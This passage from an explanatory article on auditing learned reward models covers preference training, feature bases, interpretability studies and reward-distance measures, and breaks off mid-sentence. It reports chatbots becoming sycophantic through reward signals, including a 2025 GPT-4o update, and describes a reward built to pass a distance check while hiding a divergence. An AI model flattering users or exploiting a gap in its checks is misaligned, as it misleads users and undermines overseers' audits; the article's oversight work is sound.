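# Choosing Interpretable Features for Auditing Learned Reward Models

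## Reward models and the features they are written in

A reward model is a learned function that gives a numerical score to a response or an action. For a chatbot, the function takes the user's prompt x and a candidate response y and returns one number, the reward r(x, y). Developers train such functions because most of what a chatbot does, such as writing a letter of condolence, has no built-in measure of success like a win or loss in chess. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that developers therefore have to construct the reward for generated text from data. The data are usually human preferences, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers can also infer a reward from an agent's behavior, which is called inverse reinforcement learning.

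*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed learning what to achieve in one stage and how to achieve it in another. This separation is the reason to audit the reward model rather than just watch the chatbot. The paper argued that anyone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for. That is a little strong, because training only approximately maximises the reward. A perfect description of the reward would tell an auditor what behaviour training encourages, which is worth knowing before deployment, but somewhat less about how the chatbot ends up behaving.

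### Training on comparisons

An annotator reads one prompt and two responses and picks the better response. To turn many such picks into a score, developers most often use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for pairwise contests. It gives the probability that a judge picks y₁ over y₂ as

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training then adjusts the reward model until the picks in the data become as probable as possible. If y⁺ is the response the annotator chose and y⁻ the one they rejected, the loss (the quantity training tries to make small) for that pair is

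L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The loss on a pair is 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores the chosen response two points below.

Only differences between scores enter this formula. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the method as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. If the score simply adds a term for a property that both responses share, such as the topic of the user's question, that term cancels.

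The annotator's label also doesn't record the reasons for the choice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) criticizes the Bradley–Terry objective for fitting the choice without identifying which qualities decided it or how much each one counted. If annotators keep choosing the more accurate of two answers, and that answer is usually also the longer one, a reward model that scores length will fit the labels about as well as one that scores accuracy. Developers can't tell which of the two models they have from high agreement with annotators.

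### How the score shapes the chatbot

With the reward model in hand, developers turn to the chatbot, which this literature calls the policy. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers also subtract a penalty, the KL penalty, that grows as the policy drifts away from a frozen copy of itself from before this stage. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from the formula for what a perfect optimiser would produce under this trade-off:

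π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)).

π₀ is the frozen copy, π is the policy after training, and β sets how strongly training favours high reward. If two responses are equally likely under π₀ and their rewards differ by two points, π produces the higher-reward response about 7 times as often as the other at β = 1, and about 400 times as often at β = 3.

Shapira and colleagues use the formula to work out when training makes a given habit more common. Each response has a weight, exp(β r), and the habit becomes more common exactly when responses that show it have a higher average weight than responses that lack it. So a small bias in the reward can produce a strong habit in the chatbot if the optimisation pressure is high enough. The effect fades when the original model almost never or almost always shows the habit, because there is little to reweight. Their result assumes exact optimisation,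 which real training only approximates.

Developers can also use the score without further training. They sample N responses, score them all and return the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N. Raising N has roughly the same effect as raising β.

### The last layer

Developers typically build a reward model out of a language model. Where the language model would predict the next word, they attach what Lambert calls a linear head, a small final layer that turns the network's internal state at the last token of the response (a token is a word or a piece of one) into a single score. In symbols:

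r(x, y) = wᵀφ(x, y) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ.

φ (phi) is that internal state, a list of n numbers which the network computes from the prompt and response together. w is a list of n weights, which training fixes once and which then stay the same for every prompt. The score is a weighted sum. In the open reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, takes apart, n is 4,096. (Nadaf's version adds a constant b to the sum, but b cancels in any comparison.) *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) sets out the same architecture and calls φ a "preference representation".

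Putting the weighted sum into the Bradley–Terry formula gives σ(wᵀ(φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂))). *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that w is a direction in n-dimensional space and that the reward model favours whichever response lies further along it.

Auditors call each entry of φ a feature, meaning a measurable property of the response that enters the score, and the corresponding entry of w its weight. These terms make the reward model sound more transparent than it is. Although the sum is linear, the network that computes φ is not, and nobody chose the entries of φ to mean something. A single feature might respond partly to politeness, partly to French and partly to the presence of a numbered list. Some models also have more than one w. ArmoRM, the other model Nadaf examines, has 19 sets of weights for 19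 objectives and mixes them differently depending on the prompt, so Nadaf uses their average as an approximation.

### One reward, many bases

The entries of φ are also arbitrary in a stricter sense. Take any invertible n × n matrix A, meaning any recipe for mixing the features into n new ones that a second recipe can undo. Replace φ by Aφ and w by A⁻ᵀw, the inverse transpose of A applied to w. Then

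(A⁻ᵀw)ᵀ(Aφ) = wᵀA⁻¹Aφ = wᵀφ.

A feature basis is a set of features used to describe a reward model, and each reward function has infinitely many. Switching from one basis to another changes the features and their weights but not the reward function, so every response keeps exactly the same score.

An example with two features shows what this means for an auditor. Let φ₁ measure how accurate an answer is and φ₂ how much it agrees with the user, and let w = (1, 1). Rotating the features by 45 degrees gives ψ₁ = (φ₁ + φ₂)/√2, a sort of overall merit, and ψ₂ = (φ₂ − φ₁)/√2, the surplus of agreement over accuracy. The new weights are √2 on overall merit and 0 on the surplus.

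| Answer | Accuracy φ₁ | Agreement φ₂ | Overall merit ψ₁ | Surplus ψ₂ | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt correction | 3 | 1 | 2.83 | −1.41 | 4 |
| Flattering error | 1 | 3 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4 |

In the original basis, a reader sees that a point of agreement adds as much reward as a point of accuracy, which should raise concern. In the rotated basis, the same reader sees one feature with a nonzero weight and one with a weight of zero. The obvious way to shorten the report is to delete the zero-weight feature, which changes no score.

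However, dropping the surplus feature hides the problem. Suppose the developers intended to reward accuracy alone, w* = (1, 0). After the rotation, the intended weights are 0.71 on overall merit and −0.71 on the surplus. Without the surplus feature, the learned and intended rewards are both positive multiples of overall merit, so they rank all answers identically. With the feature included, the blunt correction leads by two points under the intended reward but ties under the learned one. A description can therefore reproduce the learned reward perfectly and still lack the feature needed to express its error.

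Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, ran a rotation of this kind on an image classifier trained to recognise places. They checked each of the 256 units in one layer against a large library of labelled visual concepts, to see whether the unit responded to the same patches of image that people had labelled "lamp" or "wheel", and counted the distinct concepts that had a matching unit. When they applied a random rotation to the layer and counted again, the number had fallen by 80%. The rotated layer still supports exactly the same classifications, because the next layer can undo the rotation. The network is old and classifies pictures, so the 80% figure won't carry over to reward models, but their readability also depends on the choice of axes, even when nothing else does.

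A full change of basis preserves expressive power, the range of reward functions that can be written in a given set of features. Expressive power is lost when people alter the basis to make it readable. They may drop features, as Luo and colleagues do when they derive a basis that spans the whole space (4,096 directions for one of their models) and then examine only the top 100. They may replace a direction in φ with a named measurement, such as "politeness", that only partly overlaps with it. Or they may limit how many features can be active at once, as one common kind of sparse autoencoder does (a network that rewrites φ as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary). When Nadaf rewrites the reward in terms of those entries, the result only approximates the original reward.

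The layer also limits what any basis can express. If φ is the same for two responses, changing the basis won't separate them. No basis for φ can express the intended reward if that reward depends on information φ leaves out.

### What the auditor has to choose

The person who has to use the audit is often a compliance reader, someone who checks a system against written requirements and has no machine-learning training. So the auditor has to choose a feature basis that meets two demands at once. It has to be readable: the compliance reader can use the features to predict, and to question, which responses the reward model scores higher. And it has to be expressive enough that a divergence would show up in it, a divergence being a difference between the learned reward and the intended one that changes which behaviour comes out ahead. (Doubling every weight is no divergence, since every response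 keeps its rank.)

Either demand is easy to meet alone. The 4,096 raw entries of φ include everything the score depends on, but a compliance officer could do nothing with them. The auditor can also rotate the axes until the first one points along w, then report a single feature with a single weight. That description is short and exact but circular, because it explains a high reward only by the reward being high.

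Rewarding an assistant for agreeing with its user is a good test case for a feature basis because it has happened in a deployed model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Offline evaluations and trials with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy specifically. OpenAI began rolling the update back three days after the launch.

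Shapira and colleagues looked for the same bias in public reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts.

A positive weight on a feature called "agrees with the user" could be innocent, because people may prefer agreement when the user is right. That is a reason to hesitate before adding the feature to the report with an alarm for positive weights. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one in three datasets of human comparisons. The gaps were modest, at 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and were often largest where the user was right and agreement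 was appropriate. On invalid moral and interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in one dataset and slightly negative in another.

To expose this divergence, the basis needs a single feature for agreement with a mistaken user. Adding a separate feature for "the user is mistaken" doesn't help, because it depends only on the prompt. It has the same value for both responses, so it cancels out of every comparison in a weighted sum.

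## What a compliance reader needs from a feature

Suppose a compliance officer receives an audit of her company's reward model. The audit lists features with their weights, and one entry is "agrees with a user who is mistaken about a fact: +0.8". She has to check each weight against the company's written policy, which requires the assistant to correct factual errors. She also needs to predict from the list which of two responses the reward model would score higher, because +0.8 means little to her until she knows how it affects the scores of actual responses. And she has to notice entries that shouldn't be there, such as a reward for length alone.

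To check a weight, a compliance reader needs to know which sign the policy calls for. *SEAL*, by Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, presents a method for auditing reward models that separates "target" features, which express desired values, from "spoiler" features, which express undesired ones. Ideally, an auditor has the policy's owner make that split before anyone sees the weights, because people who have seen them can usually think of a reason why a surprising one is fine.

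### Ten properties of a feature

The word "interpretable" is too vague to guide the choice of features. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) reviews 106 papers that use the term or a close equivalent. Only 30 define it, even briefly, and only one measures interpretability directly with a user study. Zytek and colleagues divide interpretability into ten properties, drawing on their work with specialists in child welfare, online education, cybersecurity, healthcare and satellite monitoring.

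| Property | Meaning | Example | Who mainly needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Correlates with what the model predicts | Horsepower, for a car's top speed | People studying the model |
| Model-compatible | The model can take it as input without an error | A colour turned into a yes/no value | People studying the model |
| Model-ready | Has the exact form that the model used in training | Horsepower on a normalised scale | People studying the model |
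| Readable | Uses only words and codes the reader knows | "Mother is missing date of birth", not "M_miss_DOB" | People making real-world decisions |
| Human-worded | Uses the phrasing most natural to the reader | "The child has no siblings", not "the child has siblings: FALSE" | People making real-world decisions |
| Understandable | Refers to a real-world quantity the reader can reason about | Age, not the logarithm of humidity | People making real-world decisions |
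| Meaningful | The reader has reason to think it bears on the outcome | Horsepower, but not colour, for top speed | Everyone |
| Abstract concept | Combines several measurements into one familiar idea | "Participation", from hours of video watched and homework attempts | Everyone |
| Trackable | Leads back to the raw data behind it | Mean heart rate, shown with the full recording | Everyone |
| Simulatable | The reader could recompute it from the raw data | "Total miles travelled per year", not "yearly miles travelled" | Everyone |

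Zytek and colleagues distinguish five groups of users. Developers and theorists want to understand the model, so they mostly need the first three properties. Decision makers use a model's output in their jobs, and their decisions affect impacted users. Both of these groups mostly need readable, human-worded and understandable features. Ethicists, who check a model's fairness and accountability, may need either kind, depending on their training and purpose.

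A compliance reader shares an ethicist's goals and is trained as a decision maker. She wants to know about the model but can't read the features it uses. Somebody has to translate them into named features, and the names may describe the originals only roughly.

The scheme is also limited to data in tables, and Zytek and colleagues say that text needs its own discussion. Some of the properties are harder to achieve in text. A child's age is a number in a record, but there is no agreed formula for politeness, so a politeness feature can't be simulatable in the strict sense. The auditor can still make it trackable by marking the passages of a response that raised its value.

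### When readable features still confuse

Readable wording was not enough for child-welfare screeners, who decide whether a report of possible child abuse needs further investigation. They had a risk score from 1 to 20, computed by a lasso regression, which is a weighted sum like the last layer of a reward model, fitted in a way that pushes many weights to zero. The model used more than 400 features, all written by people in natural language. Zytek and colleagues showed screeners how much individual features had contributed to each score, and found that most of the confusion and distrust came from the features rather than from the model or the type of explanation.

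Some of the confusion came from wording, as with the feature "role of child is sibling is FALSE", which is readable but takes a while to work out. Other features were clearly worded but seemed irrelevant to screeners, who couldn't see what a family's food aid had to do with the risk of abuse. One expert saw that two parents' missing dates of birth had significantly lowered a risk score, and couldn't imagine how that protected a child. Zytek and colleagues describe this confusion but don't measure its effect on decisions.

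A screener wants help with a case, so a designer might reasonably leave out a feature that makes no sense to her. A compliance reader needs to see such a feature if it has a large weight, because in an audit that is a finding. If the auditor chose features for how meaningful they look, the report would omit the entries the reader is supposed to notice. The auditor should therefore keep these entries and let the reader judge whether they are meaningful.

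Combining features to reduce overload can also hide information. Zytek and colleagues suggest adding up referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse. That loses little if the model treats the three alike. But an auditor who merged agreement with mistaken users into a general "agreeableness" feature could no longer tell whether the reward model favors agreeing with users who are wrong.

### What the law asks for

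The law doesn't determine which features to choose. Under Annex IV of the EU AI Act, the technical documentation of a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, must include what the system is designed to optimise for and the relevance of its different parameters. Annex XI has a similar item for general-purpose models. On a plain reading, a provider could meet the optimisation requirement by describing its intentions, even if the reward model had learned something else.

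Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations deploying them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its capacities and limitations, and that they stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. The EU's older General Data Protection Regulation requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) mentions that requirement as one motive for research on interpretable models.

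These provisions call for understanding but don't prescribe a form of explanation, such as a list of features or a maximum length. An auditor can find out whether a particular report produces that understanding only by testing it on readers.

### What people learn from an explained reward

In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) proposed four ways to test whether a person has understood a reward function. The person can describe what the robot is rewarded for, pick the real features out of a longer list and weigh them, choose the best of several behaviours, or demonstrate the best behaviour. Choosing between behaviours is closest to predicting which response a reward model scores higher, and it is measured by the share of correct choices.

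A reader who understands a reward model's features may still mispredict its behaviour. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) ran a factor analysis on measures of how closely a person's reward function matches an agent's and found two components, one for the match between features and weights and one for the match between the resulting behaviours. Compliance readers need both kinds of match, so an auditor should test for each.

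*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that people understood a reward less well and reported a higher workload as the number of features grew. Showing them the reward function directly was effective regardless of the number of features, but full information was associated with a higher workload. Grouping the features into broader concepts supported understanding better than any method except direct display, and it was associated with a lower workload when the reward was complex.

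Grouping only helps if the groups follow the reward, however. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, showed people simplified maps of a 5 × 5 grid in which each square had a reward between −1 and +1. Each map merged the squares into one to eight regions. To make good maps, the researchers chose regions Z that maximise

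I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z),

where I(Y; Z) is the information a region carries about the reward Y, I(X; Z) is the information it carries about which square X it came from, and β sets the price of detail. They also made maps that were just as detailed but grouped the squares by column or row, whatever their reward. A map's distortion was the mean squared error of the best guess at a square's reward from its region alone.

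The analysis excluded six of the 51 participants. After seeing a map, participants ranked features by importance and then tried to draw the best route through the grid. The ranking score is the number of pairwise comparisons shared by a participant's ranking and the true one, divided by the number of distinct comparisons across both. (If the truth is A > B > C and a participant answers A > C > B, the rankings share two of four comparisons, so the score is 0.5.) On a grid with random rewards, distortion correlated at −0.83 with the ranking score and −0.68 with route quality. Workload rose with detail (a correlation of 0.53), but this link wasn't statistically significant on a second grid with smoothly varying rewards.

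A second experiment, with 47 people and rewards attached to colours, linked distortion to worse rankings but not to worse routes. Sanneman and colleagues suspect that the experiment's more complicated pictures caused this. The column maps matter most for an audit. A reader can learn far less from one report than from another of the same short length.

People can be unable to use a reward function even when it is stated accurately. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), participants had to pick reward functions that would improve an agent's behaviour. Given only the reward functions, they succeeded 65% of the time on average, and 55% of them did no better than random. When they also saw an alignment score for the reward functions, they succeeded 93% of the time. The study concerned tools for practitioners, so compliance readers may well find raw reward functions even harder to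 use.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues asked 124 people to work out how an agent played a simple strategy game. Bars showed how much of each type of reward the agent predicted, and saliency maps showed what it was focusing on. Only people who saw both understood the agent significantly better than the control group did.

Some evidence suggests that feature explanations help people fix a reward. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people demonstrated tasks to correct a robot's misaligned reward. Their demonstrations improved the reward more if they had first seen an explanation in terms of features than if they had watched the robot act or received no guidance. The explanation was combined with a learning rule that gave different demonstrations different weights, so the gain can't be credited to the explanation alone.

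### Noticing what is wrong

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the main conditions, everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but the model used either two features or eight, and people either saw its weights or didn't. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature model with its weights were best at guessing what it would predict.

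The next apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see that weight corrected the price less than people who couldn't. A repeat with 750 new people and lower prices gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload. In their fourth experiment, they added a note for some participants pointing out the apartment's odd layout, and the difference essentially disappeared. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who could see its weights caught its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. This supports having the policy's owner commit to the expected signs first. The analogy with auditing is limited because the participants were pricing apartments and were not asked whether $350,000 per bathroom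 was reasonable.

The choice of examples matters too. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected an agent in a grid game and then decided whether to accept an updated version. The game's reward had five features: 4 points for a blue ball, 2 for a green one, −2 for a red one, −3 for lava and −0.1 for each step. One group watched the old and new agents side by side on the board they had just corrected. Another group watched them on a board where the two agents' scores differed most.

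When the update had made the agent worse across a fixed set of 18 boards, the second group chose correctly 72.7% of the time and the first group 42.0%, where chance was 50%. Yet the two groups were about equally satisfied, with average ratings of 4.90 and 4.98, and the first group felt more strongly that the demonstrations had shown them how their feedback changed the agent. An auditor will therefore learn very little about whether a report works by asking readers if they found it helpful.

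### An acceptance test

Before anyone relies on a report, the auditor can test it on people who resemble its readers. The test should cover the number of features, how accurate readers' predictions are, how confident readers are, and whether they can spot an altered weight. None of these experiments tested compliance officers on a reward model for text, so the auditor must use judgement to set the pass marks.

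The apartment study compared two features with eight, and the grid maps had at most eight regions, so neither supports a list of 50. An auditor can reasonably start with fewer than ten features and add more as long as readers still do well on the rest of the test. A misleading report can easily meet a limit on length by bundling everything into one feature such as "overall quality".

To test whether the report helps readers predict the reward model's preferences, the auditor gives them the report and new pairs of responses with the scores hidden, then asks which response in each pair the model prefers. A control group does the same without the report. Reward models learn from human choices, so people will often guess right by following their own taste, and only the improvement over the control group is evidence that the report helps. The test also needs enough pairs to distinguish improvement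 from chance, since someone flipping a coin on 100 pairs will get between 40 and 60 right about 95% of the time.

A report can pass this part while naming the wrong feature. Say the reward model scores length alone, the report claims that it scores accuracy, and the longer answer is the more accurate one in 90% of pairs. A careful reader will then predict 90% of the preferences correctly. If the auditor instead picks equal numbers of pairs where the longer answer is more accurate and where it is less accurate, she drops to 50%. So the test needs pairs that pull apart features which usually go together. (Where a language model wrote a feature's description, a low score may also mean that the description is poor.)

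*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of doubtful explanations that predict well. The researchers trained a language model to state, in sentences, which behaviours made a reward model prefer one response to another. For one reward model, the best version's explanations identified the preferred response 91.6% of the time. The researchers then had another language model add each behaviour to the losing response and remove it from the winning one. The reward rose after the addition and fell after the removal for only 48.4% of the behaviours. The explainer was also given the winning response before it wrote each explanation, so the 91.6% figure is weak evidence of how well a reader would predict the preference in a new pair.

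The auditor can easily measure confidence at the same time. After each prediction, the reader states how likely she is to be right, and the auditor subtracts her accuracy from her average confidence. A reader who is 85% confident and 65% accurate is overconfident by 20 points. In the first apartment experiment, people with the two-feature visible model were slightly more confident in its predictions than people with the eight-feature hidden one (0.25 points on a five-point scale), but they didn't follow the predictions more closely. The difference in confidence wasn't significant in the repeat. A bad report can score well on this measure. If the report is useless and the reader knows she is guessing, she will be 50% confident and 50% accurate, which is perfect calibration. A misleading report can score just as well on easy pairs, so the auditor should separately check her confidence on the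 pairs where the learned and intended rewards disagree.

For the last part, someone deliberately changes a weight in the report, such as by turning a penalty for agreeing with mistaken users into a reward. Readers get the policy and either the altered report or the original, and mark any entry that conflicts with the policy. The auditor needs both versions because a reader who marks everything will catch every fault. If readers flag the entry in 80% of altered reports and 60% of originals, the report has improved detection by only 20 percentage points. Altering the reward model itself and generating a new report is even better, because it also tests whether the change appears in the report.

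A misleading report can pass a planted-fault test if the altered weight belongs to a feature already on the list. Readers may catch a flipped sign on "agrees with a mistaken user" every time and still be unable to see that the model rewards confident tone, if the list has no entry for tone. This kind of pass is less likely if someone who hasn't seen the list chooses the fault. But that person can only plant faults she has thought of, so the auditor still needs to measure how much of the reward model's score the listed features fail to reproduce.

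## Measuring what a set of features leaves out

Take a reward model r and a list of named features f₁, …, fₖ. The auditor finds the weighted sum of the features that comes closest to r and reports the weights v₁, …, vₖ. Whatever the sum fails to reproduce is the residual:

e(x, y) = r(x, y) − (v₁f₁(x, y) + … + vₖfₖ(x, y)).

The auditor wants to know whether the residual could hide a divergence. Part of the residual may be harmless, because two reward functions can give different numbers to every response and still train the same chatbot. An auditor who doesn't remove such differences first will waste features explaining them.

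### Differences that change nothing

Adding any function f(x) of the prompt alone to the reward, such as a score for the topic of the user's question, changes no Bradley–Terry probability, because f(x) cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) proves this for rankings of any number of responses, and also proves that the best policy under entropy-regularised training doesn't change. The KL-penalised policy doesn't change either, since exp(β(r + f)) = exp(βf(x)) · exp(βr), and the first factor is equal for all responses to a prompt, so it drops out when their probabilities are normalised.

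Prompt effects can make a description look much better than it is. If half the variance in the scores comes from the prompt, a list of prompt topics could explain 50% of the variance without predicting a single preference. The auditor can prevent this by subtracting from each score the average score of responses to the same prompt, and doing the same to each feature. (If the developer also uses the score to compare responses across prompts, for instance to block everything below a fixed threshold, f(x) does matter.)

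Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change the ranking of responses, but it can affect how a chatbot is trained. Doubling r has the same effect as doubling β, so a report on the weights should also state β.

For agents that act over many steps, such as robots, there is a less obvious kind of equivalence. Their reward r(s, a, s′) depends on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′. Potential shaping picks any function Φ of the state and changes the reward to

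r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Imagine a robot that earns one point for reaching a charger. Let Φ be minus the number of steps to the charger, and let γ = 1. The robot now also gains a point for each step towards the charger and loses one for each step away. If it starts three steps away, every route that ends at the charger collects exactly three extra points, however much the robot wanders. A compliance reader might well object to the reward for progress, although it has no effect on which route is best.

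A chatbot's response can count as a single action that ends the episode. If Φ is zero at the end, shaping subtracts Φ(x) from the reward, and Φ(x) again depends only on the prompt.

If the rules for how actions lead to new states are fixed, designers can also move reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing how policies rank, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) draws on a proof that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by shaping, positive scaling and this kind of redistribution.

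### Picking the most readable equivalent

If many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, the auditor may as well show the reader the simplest one. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, turn this into an optimisation problem. They define a cost J that is low for readable rewards, then search the rewards equivalent to r for the one with the lowest cost:

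r′ = argmin J(r̂) over all r̂ equivalent to r.

The algorithm treats rewards as equivalent if they differ only by potential shaping. It represents the potential Φ with a small neural network, or with a table of one value per state if there are few states. It computes the shaped reward on a sample of transitions, measures the loss, and adjusts Φ by gradient descent until the loss stops falling. It needs only the outputs of r, so it works regardless of how the reward model was built or trained.

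Jenner and Gleave try two types of cost. A sparsity cost averages |r̂|, or log(1 + |r̂|), over transitions, so that a reader has only a few nonzero rewards to look at. A smoothness cost does the same for the change in reward from one step to the next, which lets the reader follow a trend. They leave positive scaling out of the equivalence class. (With scaling included, the sparsity cost would shrink every reward towards zero.)

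They tested the method on a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 1 on a single goal square. They then obscured this reward by shaping it, in one case with random potentials. Preprocessing recovered something close to the original each time. It also recovered a denser reward for following a diagonal path.

Results were worse for learned rewards. On the grid, a reward model trained on synthetic preference comparisons still looked very noisy after preprocessing, and one inferred from demonstrations was even further from the true reward. In mountain car, a standard task in which a car must build momentum to climb a hill, preprocessing made two learned rewards much simpler but left some noise. When Jenner and Gleave shaped the true mountain-car reward by hand and preprocessed it, the noise didn't appear. They conclude that the leftover noise probably reflects real errors in the learned rewards. That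 is useful to an auditor, but their only evidence for readability is before-and-after plots, and they didn't test any readers.

Preprocessing helps less with chatbot reward models. The only shaping available is a function of the prompt, so after the auditor subtracts each prompt's average reward, shaping can't simplify the reward any further. Readability then depends on the choice of features.

### Distances between reward functions

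The average squared difference between two rewards can be a badly misleading measure of how differently they rank policies. Skalse and colleagues point out that R and 100R are far apart by this measure even though they rank all policies identically. It also places a tiny reward close to its negative, although the two rank policies in opposite orders.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance called EPIC that removes the harmless differences first. EPIC replaces each reward R by a standard version

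C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, A and S′ are randomly drawn states and actions. Roughly, this subtracts the average reward available from the current state and adds the discounted average available from the next one, which cancels any shaping. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a sample of transitions and converts it into a distance:

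D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated rewards 0.71, and opposite rewards 1. For a chatbot, the method amounts to subtracting each prompt's average score from the scores of its responses, then correlating the results for the two rewards.

Outside benchmarks, an auditor rarely has the intended reward as a function to compare with. However, the report's weighted sum of features is itself a reward function, so the auditor can measure its distance from the learned reward. EPIC also comes with a guarantee about regret, meaning the reward an agent loses by optimising the wrong function. For a learned reward R and a description at distance D from it, the regret of optimising the description is at most

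16K‖R‖₂D / (1 − γ).

‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the reward. K is large if the optimised agents often visit transitions that are rare in the sample, and a small distance then guarantees very little.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to exploit this weakness. In a maze, Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017 on data from an agent moving at random. On data from an expert, it was 0.00005, the same as the estimated distance between the true reward and itself. Agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4 under the true reward, while agents trained on the true reward scored −5.2. Another learned reward was about twice as far from the true reward on the random data, at 0.036, but agents trained on it scored −5.5. Only a mixture of random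 and expert data revealed how much Mirage differed from the true reward, with a distance of 0.397.

Later distances differ in which changes to a reward they ignore. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) presents DARD, which evaluates rewards only on transitions that can happen, but must assume that the environment's rules are known and will stay much the same. The STARC distances also ignore the redistribution of reward between outcomes, and they give both lower and upper bounds on worst-case regret. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments and found that the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. In a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, however, their sampled estimate of the distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.9 instead of 0. The estimates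 still put the test rewards in the right order, so they are safer for ranking descriptions than for deciding whether a single description is accurate enough.

An auditor should check which differences between rewards a distance measure ignores. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) discusses one measure that is zero whenever two rewards have the same optimal policies, and another that can be zero when the rewards differ only in situations no policy reaches. Either could be reasonable, but a difference in a situation that looks unreachable today may matter after the product changes.

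### Measures of omission

For reward models of text, researchers more often report how well the features predict scores or choices. Variance explained is the share of the score's variance that the weighted sum of the features reproduces, 1 − Var(e)/Var(r). An auditor should compute it after subtracting the prompt averages. Small errors on every response can lower it as much as large errors on a few, but the large errors are more likely to be a divergence.

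Agreement on pairs is the share of pairs in which the weighted sum and the reward model score the same response higher. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't account for margins, so reversing a near-tie lowers agreement as much as reversing a five-point lead. Agreement also depends heavily on how many easy pairs the test contains.

Recovered signal divides the features' gain over chance by the gain of an unrestricted model. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, calculate it as

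(AUC of the features − 0.5) / (AUC of the unrestricted model − 0.5).

AUC is the probability that the model predicts a bigger advantage for the first response in a random pair where the judge chose it than in a random pair where the judge chose the second. Guessing gives 0.5. Dividing by the unrestricted model's gain is fair because human choices are too noisy for anyone to predict perfectly. On this measure, a short list of features recovered about two thirds of the signal on average.

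Movva and colleagues wanted to explain human choices, but an audit needs to explain the reward model's choices. If a reward model has learned to score a confident tone higher and annotators don't prefer that tone, a tone feature won't help predict the annotators' choices. The auditor should therefore use the reward model's choices as the labels. The unrestricted model is then the reward model itself, with an AUC of 1.

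Concept completeness comes from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, who worked with classifiers of images and text. They split the classifier into an early part, which computes an internal state, and a late part, which turns that state into an answer. They then trained a small network g to reconstruct the internal state from the concept scores alone, fed the reconstruction into the late part and checked the answers. Completeness is

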